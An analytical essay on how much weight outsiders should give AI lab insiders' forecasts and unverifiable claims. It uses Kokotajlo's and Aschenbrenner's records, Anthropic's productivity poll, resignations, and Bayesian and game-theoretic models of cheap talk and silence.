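| April 2025 | After leaving | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | After leaving | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | After leaving | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

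The two disagreed most before Kokotajlo had any access, when their medians were 31 years apart. His early date for AGI therefore can't have come from working at OpenAI.

His median did fall from 2029 to 2027 by December 2022, and of all the changes in his forecasts, this one is the most likely to reflect inside access. While at OpenAI he wrote that he could not discuss all his reasons, but that outsiders could work out most of them from public information. Some of what he learned inside made him expect AGI sooner, and some made him expect it later. Public evidence was also leading outsiders to forecast earlier dates. In July 2022 Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after seeing how badly he had underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By January 2024 he expected AGI in 14 years, down from 28.

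Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, as it should have if OpenAI's secrets had kept it early and were going out of date. But he credited the first part of the shift mainly to an argument by Lifland and another outside forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. People who had never lost any access also moved their forecasts later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026.

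Both men then reversed course and shortened their timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, gives their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts mainly because of public evidence. METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. They also gave a little weight to researchers at the labs who expected automated AI research even sooner.

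These shifts suggest that Kokotajlo has mostly been responding to the same evidence as outsiders since he left. The comparison is imperfect, because he and Lifland influence each other and he still talks to people at the labs, so resigning reduced his access but didn't end it.

The record of Kokotajlo's forecasts is also thinnest for his years at OpenAI, when he knew most. According to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog written by one of his later co-authors, OpenAI limited how much he could speculate in public. He had promised a sequel to his 2021 story, covering 2027 and beyond, but it did not appear while he worked there. His medians from that time survive, but there is no detailed forecast to compare with the 2021 story.

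### The record of AI 2027

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 and described how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Its stated sources included trends, war games, expert advice and experience at OpenAI. By then Kokotajlo's inside knowledge was most of a year old, much older than the 2.5-month lead that Buck estimates for current employees.

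Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI might take decades but cannot arrive in the past, so the later half of the probability is spread over many more years.

Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario overall, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the errors went in both directions.

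| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A lab worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading lab's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among top US labs |

In the last row, Kokotajlo's team overestimated the leading company's advantage, even though experience inside a lab might be expected to help with that forecast. The team's SWE-bench error was more ordinary, since survey respondents made a similar one, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

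The scenario said that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, and this held up well. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit security flaws had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) cites this as one of several unnerving parallels. Its forecasters had worked with Kokotajlo's team in 2025 but expected superhuman coders only in 2032, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. They have since moved their forecast to 2031.

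In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included. In the scenario, China was also supposed to consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. An author at Second Thoughts argues that the overall pace matters less than how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. That speed-up was well behind the scenario's, partly because the scenario began with an estimate of it that Kokotajlo's team now thinks was too high.

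All these grades concern the scenario's early chapters, but its central claim is about 2027. Kokotajlo has moved back towards that date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence next year. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, the researcher debating him, puts it at about 20%. We can't tell whether the 2027 median Kokotajlo held at OpenAI was better than the later ones he adopted after leaving until that question is settled.

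### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, soon after leaving, Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". His argument multiplied two trends. The computing power used for training was growing by a factor of about $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2, each year, and better algorithms were making that power go about 3.2 times further each year. Together they amounted to a factor of

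$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10$

a year, or 10,000 in the four years from GPT-4's release to 2027. Further gains would come from turning chatbots into agents.

He wrote that everything in the essay came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". He also claimed that a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the labs, had correctly predicted recent advances because they "trusted the trendlines". By his account, then, they were right mainly because they believed public evidence that others dismissed.

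*Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track: growth in AI's abilities, growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and the surge in investment. One was wrong, two were still open, and two were too far off to judge. The grader built a website around the scorecard and had a lot of help from Claude with the research and drafting, so the verdicts are best read as one informed reader's opinion.

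His prediction about investment was the most clearly vindicated, and actual investment has exceeded his figures. Gossip may have helped him. The essay opens with talk of companies' plans growing from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones, and someone in San Francisco could hear about those plans before they were public.

Aschenbrenner's clear mistake was about technical secrets. He expected open-weight models to fade because the leading American labs would keep their best algorithms to themselves. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were three to six months behind the best closed ones. One reader objected that this is still a large gap, and the labs do remain ahead. But Aschenbrenner seems to have overvalued the labs' secrets, even though a former employee might be expected to know how much they are worth.

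The scorecard also rated AI revenue as behind his forecast of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure in July, so the verdict depends on whether the forecast was for one company or several.

Aschenbrenner published his forecasts too soon after leaving to allow a before-and-after comparison, and no similar series of his earlier forecasts is available. His case mainly shows that a former insider could make a good two-year forecast of investment and computing power from trends that anyone could have plotted.

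### Why might insiders expect AGI sooner?

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both expected AGI much sooner than most outsiders did. Such a difference has at least six possible explanations, and they have different implications for what happens when people change jobs.

| Explanation | On joining a lab | After leaving | On moving to a rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Forecasts soon change, in either direction, and become more accurate | The extra accuracy fades as the evidence becomes public or out of date | Forecasts change again, mostly about the new employer |
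| Technical expertise | Accuracy improves slowly with experience | Little change | Little change |
| Selection | No change, because the person already expected fast progress | No change | No change |
| Shared culture | Forecasts drift towards colleagues' views, even on subjects where the lab has no special evidence | Forecasts drift towards the views of new friends and colleagues | Forecasts drift towards the new lab's views |
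| Financial incentives | Public forecasts favour the company, but private ones may not | The bias ends when the person no longer has a financial interest | The bias switches to the new employer |
| Attention to one's own project | The person becomes optimistic about that project but not about others | The optimism fades | The optimism moves to the new project |

Kokotajlo's record offers little support for the private evidence explanation, apart from the two-year shift when he joined OpenAI. The other five explanations don't require insiders to know anything secret.

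Technical expertise could explain why his 2021 forecasts were better on how AI systems would work than on propaganda or chip factories. It could also explain why his forecasts did not change suddenly when he left. But expertise alone does not lead people to expect AGI early, since many experts outside the labs expected it much later than he did.

People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to work at a lab. Kokotajlo is an example, and he gave Collier a clearer one, Shane Legg, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s and co-founded DeepMind because of it. A survey of DeepMind's staff when it was founded would have found that they expected AGI early, but access to DeepMind's research could not have been the reason.

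Shared culture is harder to rule out, because people can keep a lab's assumptions after they leave. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* raises this objection to the scenario. Kokotajlo's departure shows that he disagreed with OpenAI in at least one serious way, but he could still share most of its starting assumptions. Culture can also spread beyond the labs. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

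A new employee's forecasts could become more like their colleagues' because of private evidence or the lab's culture. To distinguish these causes, researchers could ask new employees about something on which the lab has no special evidence, such as how quickly courts will adopt AI. If those forecasts also move towards colleagues' views, culture is probably a cause. Researchers could also check whether the forecasts become more accurate, since private evidence should improve accuracy but culture might not.

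Kokotajlo's record is weak evidence that financial incentives shape insiders' forecasts. He kept his 2027 median for months after he left OpenAI, then publicly moved it to a later year even though he had become famous for a scenario named after 2027. He told 80,000 Hours that lab leaders' statements might well contain marketing hype, but that many researchers inside and outside the companies believe them. But leaving a lab does not always end the financial interest. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time his essay appeared, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). An investor has reason to judge AI progress accurately when trading, but also to persuade others that the field is important.

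The last explanation comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who described the "inside view" in 1993. Kahneman had once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum. Its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The members had based their estimates on the details of their own project and ignored the base rate, even though one of them knew it.

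Lab researchers could easily do the same. Someone who has just solved three problems in a new training method may expect to solve the fourth by summer, without asking how many promising methods have failed at that stage. Lab staff show signs of such optimism when they judge their own tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. A METR study of software developers had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two, and he and his co-authors think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the effect.

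But the outside view needs a suitable set of past cases, and people disagree about which to use. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are extrapolating the wrong trend, because growth rates have risen over the centuries. Anyone who forecast AI progress in 2021 using the base rate for overhyped technologies would have done badly.

### When selection favours people who were right

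Labs may attract people who always expected fast progress, but discounting their forecasts for that reason can be a mistake. Lifland did something similar in 2021, when his median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI and AI safety are disproportionately those who expect AGI soon. By April 2026 he had brought his median forward by more than 26 years. On the evidence so far, the people he discounted were closer to right than he was, even though they had been selected for their belief.

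Labs can also select people because their predictions came true. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo when parts of his 2021 story had begun to look prescient. An early believer who joined a lab has in effect forecast better than many outsiders, which is a reason to trust their judgment whether or not they have seen anything secret.

How much extra trust they deserve depends on how surprising the outcome was. Suppose that in 2021 a listener gave the fast-progress view a 10% chance of being right and a slower view 90%. Suppose also that the progress that followed had a 50% chance of happening under the fast view and a 10% chance under the slow one. The odds for the fast view rise from 1:9 to 5:9, so the listener should now give it about a 36% chance, which is much higher than before but still below the slow view's 64%.

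The same 36% applies to early believers who never worked at a lab. The number of lab employees who share the view matters little, because they all passed the same test with the same idea. Someone who adopted the fast view in 2025, after it had succeeded, has not passed that test. Knowing what an insider predicted before joining a lab therefore helps an outsider judge them.

### Why two famous forecasters are not enough

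Both Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner became well known partly because their forecasts did well. Kokotajlo told Collier that he knows a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought AGI would have arrived by now. Few people have heard of these forecasters, and nobody has graded their old predictions in detail. Comparing famous former employees with average outsiders would leave these insiders out and make lab experience look more valuable than it is.

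The two cases are not independent either. Both men worked at OpenAI, left in the same year, and expected the same trends to continue, so a slowdown in 2025 and 2026 would have made both their forecasts less accurate. Neither moved to a rival lab. Such a move would have helped separate the effects of a company's private evidence and culture from those of the person's own expertise.

Even a perfect record of one person's forecasts would reveal little about the effect of access, because people change their minds for many reasons. Suppose joining a lab brings the median forecast for AGI forward by one year on average, and that each person's median also moves by a typical two years for unrelated reasons. If researchers compare $n$ people who join with $n$ similar people who don't, the standard error of the difference is

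$2\sqrt{\dfrac{2}{n}} \text{ years}$

With one person in each group, the standard error is 2.8 years, which is larger than Kokotajlo's entire shift after joining OpenAI. For a one-year effect to be twice its standard error, researchers would need 32 people in each group. They would also have to recruit those people before anyone knew whose forecasts would come true.

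## How much should an uncheckable statement change an outsider's mind?

Few insiders have published enough dated forecasts for anyone to judge them by their record. More often, an outsider hears a single statement that they cannot check, such as "our new model can do most of my job". The less often insiders would say the same thing if it were false, the more the statement should change the outsider's mind.

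### Weighing a single statement

A statement's likelihood ratio is how much more probable it is that someone makes the statement if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by this ratio:

$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \dfrac{P(\text{said} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{said} \mid \text{false})}$

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a model good enough to replace its junior engineers. An executive of the lab then says in an interview that it has one. If executives would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the remark should raise the outsider's probability to 40%. If the lab instead made the claim in a formal document, which it would do 50% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false, the probability should rise to about 86%.

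| Statement | Made if true | Made if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Formal statement | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |

Even if a claim is true, a lab is less likely to state it formally than an executive is to make a remark about it. The formal statement is still stronger evidence, because the lab would very rarely make it if the claim were false.

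All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses. But it is easier to guess how often executives say such things when they are untrue than to decide how much to trust executives in general. That rate also strongly affects the result. If executives made the remark 60% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise the probability only from 20% to 25%.

People may make false statements because they exaggerate on purpose, misjudge what they have seen, or use a word such as "replace" loosely. An outsider who is sure the executive is honest should still allow for mistakes and loose wording.

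### When speaker and listener want different things

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

Suppose an unreleased model's strength is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. An employee who knows the value wants outsiders to believe it is 10 points higher. If outsiders believed exact figures, the employee would add 10. Once outsiders started subtracting 10, the employee would add 20, and so on, until outsiders learned nothing from exact figures.

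Vaguer words can still inform outsiders. Suppose outsiders take "weak" to mean about 15 and "strong" to mean about 65. An employee whose model is at 30 wants them to believe it is at 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65. Employees with weaker models therefore prefer to say "weak", and those with stronger models prefer "strong". Models below 30 average 15 and models above 30 average 65, so outsiders are right to interpret the words as they do.

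If the employee wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, the employee can credibly use at most two different words. With a gap of 2 points there could be five, and with a gap of 25 points or more outsiders would learn nothing. In the two-word case, an employee who wants to impress people tells them more by admitting a weakness than by boasting, because "weak" narrows the truth to a range of 30 points and "strong" narrows it only to a range of 70.

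In this model the listener knows what the speaker wants, but outsiders often don't know whether a lab employee wants to attract investors, frighten regulators or be accurate. Employees who speak regularly also have reputations to protect, so they have more to lose by exaggerating than the speaker in the model does.

### What silence means

An outsider can also learn from what insiders don't say. If the executive in the first example gave a long interview about the lab's models and never claimed that one could replace junior engineers, the probability would fall from 20% to about 7%. If the formal document left out the claim, the probability would fall only to about 11%, because the lab might well have left it out even if it were true.

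Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied people who can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose every lab knows its model's test score, from 0 to 100, and can choose whether to publish it. If outsiders assume that silent labs average 50, every lab with a higher score gains by publishing. The remaining silent labs then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the labs with the worst scores stay silent, so outsiders can infer that a silent lab has a low score.

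The argument works only if outsiders know that the silent party has the information and is free to share it. Most lab employees have a duty of confidentiality, and many do not know the answer in the first place. Suppose that only a share $p$ of insiders both know the score and may reveal it. An outsider's best estimate of the score behind an insider's silence is then

$100 \times \dfrac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}$

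If nine in ten insiders could speak, silence should lower the estimate from 50% to 24%. If half could, it should fall to 41%, and if only one in ten could, to 49%. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing when an ordinary employee declines to comment on a rumour.

A company's silence can be more informative, because its leaders decide what to publish. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, outsiders can more reasonably ask why another lab has not. But labs hide strong results from rivals as well as weak ones from customers, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether silence is good or bad news.

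### Did AI make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported a figure that outsiders could not check. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives less weight to a few enormous answers than an ordinary average does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later explained that the company had polled 130 people from its research teams in March about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

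In his response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research), Ryan Greenblatt took the most straightforward reading of the claim to be that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He calls this a 4x "serial labor acceleration." If he had believed the claim on this reading, he would have moved his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

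He did not believe it. His own guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he stressed that he had little confidence in either number. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would also put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. When he wrote, Anthropic had not published the poll's question or said how long people had spent answering it.

Greenblatt also pointed out that "productivity" can mean different things. Suppose an employee uses AI to make five charts in a day. Making them by hand would have taken four days, but without AI the employee would have made only one. AI made the day's tasks go four times as fast without making the day's work four times as valuable. Anthropic's question about projects that people would have done anyway should have reduced this problem, if respondents took the wording seriously. Anthropic suspects that many did not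 think carefully about the definition, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, few of whom would have had Mythos Preview, about the effects of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew an earlier METR study had found that people overestimated how much time AI saved them. The survey has problems, including a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed. Still, if people with public models report a 3x speed-up, a report of 4x from people with a better model is not very surprising, even if the true gain in value was below 2x.

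Suppose such a poll would have a 40% chance of giving an answer near 4x if the true gain were 4x, and a 20% chance if it were about 1.6x. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so an outsider who had given the 4x theory a 5% chance should raise it to about 10%.

The poll may be better evidence of how the gain has changed than of its size. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project noted that the multiplier reported in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The reported gain over having no AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always reported three times the true gain, the true multiplier would have risen from about 1.08x to 2x, and the gain would still have grown twelvefold. The starting point is uncertain, though. In another Anthropic survey, from when Claude Opus 4 was among the company's best models, staff reported a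 boost of about 50%, and from that starting point the gain grew only sixfold.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for coding drew on the poll, METR's study of developers and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research as a whole. He thought the gain was doubling about every five months. That was slower than the polls implied, partly because he gave weight to other researchers' sense of the pace.

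Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found a larger effect by starting from how much code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's total output grows by a factor of

$U = M^{\beta}$

where $M$ is the growth in code and $\beta$ is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If $\beta$ is a half and AI does not speed up anything else, $U$ is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

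However, AI-written code can be longer than human code that does the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, brings Kwa's estimate to about 2x. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate instead rises to 3.2x. Kwa settled on about 2.5x, although others at METR disagree.

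| Source | Estimate | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 4x | Output on projects they would have done anyway | Their own impressions |
| Kwa | 2.5x | Researchers' total output | Amount of code merged |
| Kokotajlo | 2x | Coding speed | METR's trial, the poll and Greenblatt's private estimate |
| Greenblatt | 1.55x | Equivalent speed-up of all staff without AI | Conversations with staff and his own use of AI |

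The estimates have quite different implications. Greenblatt thinks that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to

$(\text{labour speed})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}$

and that research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. A labour acceleration of 4x would then make AI progress about 75% faster, whereas 1.55x would make it only about 18% faster. Amodei had given a similar number in February, before staff had Mythos Preview, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models were providing an overall speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. In this case the chief executive's remark in an interview was more cautious than his staff's answers.

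Anthropic estimated that AI had made its progress less than twice as fast, not four times as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt doubts this, because by his formula a labour acceleration of about 5.3x would be enough. Anthropic has conflicting incentives. A high productivity figure makes Claude look useful, but under the company's safety policy a doubling of the pace of progress is a sign of danger, which gives it a reason to find that the pace has not doubled.

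### Where the statement appears

Greenblatt trusts specific, precise and non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. In Redwood Research's post on whether AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, he says he trusts Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks much less, particularly when Amodei has an incentive to mislead. He does not list the mechanisms, but one is probably that many people help write and check a system card. Many of its readers also work at the company and would recognise a false number.

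Claims about that code share show how the channel can matter. Amodei gave his 90% figure in an interview. *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, and explains that the leaders' higher figure includes scripts and experimental code. It also says that even 80% may be too low, because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote and other software automatically generated some of the remainder. This figure is much more useful to a reader than the one from the interview because it comes with a definition.

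Detailed documents also let readers find reasons to discount their main claims. *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of 129 cases, but in all of these the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If an executive had mentioned just the 64% in an interview, listeners could not have corrected for how the cases were chosen.

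Even a formal document can contain uncheckable claims. The Mythos Preview system card says that the model's unusually large improvement came from human research with little help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It interviewed the people involved and gave external reviewers more detail. An ordinary reader should trust the claim less than a test score in the same document, because it depends on employees' judgment of how much AI contributed and supports a conclusion that suits the company.

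Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the registration document for its stock market listing, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. This makes it unlikely that the prospectus figure of more than 90% for September 2026 is false. But the law does much less to discourage vagueness, such as leaving "contributions" undefined.

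Warnings in a filing are weaker evidence than they may seem. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to mention a danger even if they think it's unlikely.

An anonymous source who describes internal debates to a journalist may be risking a job to reveal something the employer would rather hide, which is some evidence of sincerity. But readers cannot tell what the source saw or which side the source takes in an internal dispute, so they depend on the journalist to judge both. Mills's report on fears about unreleased models cites more than two dozen people, so one person is unlikely to have invented the story, although those who talked may have been more worried than colleagues who refused.

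Anonymous statements can still persuade people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that statements by unnamed officials can increase public support for military action, because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. A hint from an unnamed lab employee that "something big is coming" could have a similar effect on people who want AI to advance.

### What a resignation shows

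Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

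Resigning over a warning makes it more credible. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that an action can reveal a hidden quality in people if it is harder for those who lack that quality. Someone who quits gives up a salary and perhaps unvested shares, and few people would do that to support a warning they did not believe. The sacrifice can be smaller than it looks, though, if the person is already rich, has another job lined up or was about to leave anyway.

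Even a large sacrifice by an insider cannot rule out an honest mistake. In the first example, executives made the claim in 30% of the cases where it was false. Suppose that half of those claims were deliberate exaggerations and half were sincere errors. If a sacrifice proved that the insider was sincere, the likelihood ratio would rise from $0.8/0.3 = 2.7$ to $0.8/0.15 = 5.3$, and the probability that the claim is true would be 57% instead of 40%. A greater sacrifice would not raise it further, because the insider could still be wrong.

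Large companies can expect some alarmed resignations even without good reason for alarm. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting publicly over safety in a given year even if the lab is behaving well. The chance that at least one will do so that year is then 95%. The number of people who leave, their jobs and what they had seen are therefore more informative than the fact that someone has left.

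Robinson's job makes the criticism of OpenAI's culture more credible, because someone who led the writing of its safety reports must have seen how the company handled safety findings. Whether AI will cause human extinction is much harder to observe from inside a lab, so Coxon's departure is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about how Anthropic behaves.

People who stay at a lab may also expect disaster. The Center for AI Safety reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. People with similar fears can disagree about whether they will do more good inside the company or outside it, so outsiders should not assume that the thousands who stay are all confident. Some may be worried but need the income or feel bound by confidentiality.

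### When colleagues share a source

Insiders who agree are often all repeating the same evidence, so their agreement can be less convincing than it seems. Suppose five employees each make the interview claim, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If each had reached this view independently, the ratios would multiply to about 135, and the outsider's probability would rise from 20% to 97%. If all five had watched the same demonstration and repeated what the presenter said, it should rise to no more than 40%.

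Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose that if the claim were false, there would be a 10% chance that a flawed internal test would mislead the whole team. Unanimous agreement then has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, and cannot raise a 20% probability above 71%, whether the team has five members or 500. Anthropic's poll had the same weakness. Asking 1,300 people instead of 130 would have made the average more precise, but would not have corrected a bias they all shared.

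Outsiders can share sources too. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both think the 4x figure is much too high, but Kokotajlo used one of Greenblatt's estimates to reach his own, and Greenblatt relied partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence against the poll than two independent estimates would be. Kwa's estimate is more independent because it starts from a count of code.

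A rumour can return to the person who started it. An outsider might publish a guess about a lab's next model, which an employee on another team reads and repeats to a friend, who then tells the outsider that someone at the lab has confirmed it. Asking "how do you know?" helps catch this. The outsider should count the separate observations behind the answers, not the people who give them.

### Mistaking secrecy for quality

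People also tend to overrate information because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments about US foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

In another experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people rate identical information as more accurate and reliable when it is labeled "secret" rather than "public". People also tend to think decisions are wiser when they believe the decisions were based on secret information.

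Professionals may make the same mistake. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's journal, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covertly acquired information must be superior. Mercado argued that open sources often equal or surpass it, even on subjects such as terrorism and weapons proliferation.

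None of this research concerned AI, where secret information often is better than public information, as GPT-4's unpublished test scores were. But it is a mistake to give the same credit to a secret of unknown quality. If a lab published a paper claiming that a new training method worked extremely well, readers would ask how large the models were, what the method was compared with and whether the gains lasted. An outsider who hears the same claim in confidence should ask the same questions, and be less convinced if there are no answers.

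An employee who overrates a confidential result may pass on the excitement without the details. If the secrecy also impresses the listener, the listener adds a second overestimate to the employee's.

### Separating what someone saw from what they predict

Insiders often combine an observation with a forecast. An employee might say, "Our new model finished nine of our ten hardest research tasks, so AI will automate AI research within a year." The employee has private information about the tasks, but the forecast also depends on judgments about costs, remaining obstacles and how often early promise leads to lasting results. Outsiders may be as good as the employee at making those judgments.

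Suppose that before hearing this, an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that some lab had such a model. The outsider would give AI a 15% chance of automating AI research within a year if the model existed, and an 8% chance if it did not. The overall probability is $0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.08$, or about 10%. If the employee's statement makes the outsider 90% sure that the model exists, the overall probability rises only to about 14%. An outsider who adopted the employee's forecast instead might have gone to 60% or more.

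The observation is usually easier to trust as well. Drake Thomas of Anthropic made a related point about reporting an AI model's verdict on information that the company cannot share. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes him as saying that it is much easier to trust that someone did not blatantly lie about the model's answer than to trust that person's judgment of a messy question when they are under pressure to reach a particular answer.

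Even an observation can contain more interpretation than it seems to. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic had mostly followed up positive claims, so it was more likely to find exaggerations than underrated contributions.

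A separate Anthropic survey of 18 people had a similar problem. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such a discussion would lead some employees to describe the same experience differently.

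Staff also believed that Claude's code had become about as good as their own. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls such impressions good evidence if nothing better is available, but hardly decisive. An outsider can ask for more direct evidence, such as how often colleagues send the code back for corrections or how many bugs appear after release.

An outsider should give an insider's forecast some weight of its own. Insiders often know things that they can't reveal or find hard to put into words, and an unusually confident forecast may be the only sign of that knowledge. In the example, the outsider might go somewhat above 14%, and further if the employee has forecast well before. But the outsider should not go higher because of the nine completed tasks, since the 14% already accounts for them.

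## What can make private evidence checkable?

Labs cannot publish all the evidence behind their claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders still have ways to rely on private evidence without seeing it. Someone they trust can inspect it, the company can face legal penalties for misstating it, or staff can record a forecast now and reveal it later.

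| Method | Who checks | What outsiders can rely on | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Experts with access to the lab | The experts' judgment of the lab's claims | Redacted evidence |
| Reports to a state | State officials | The company's duty to report | The reports |
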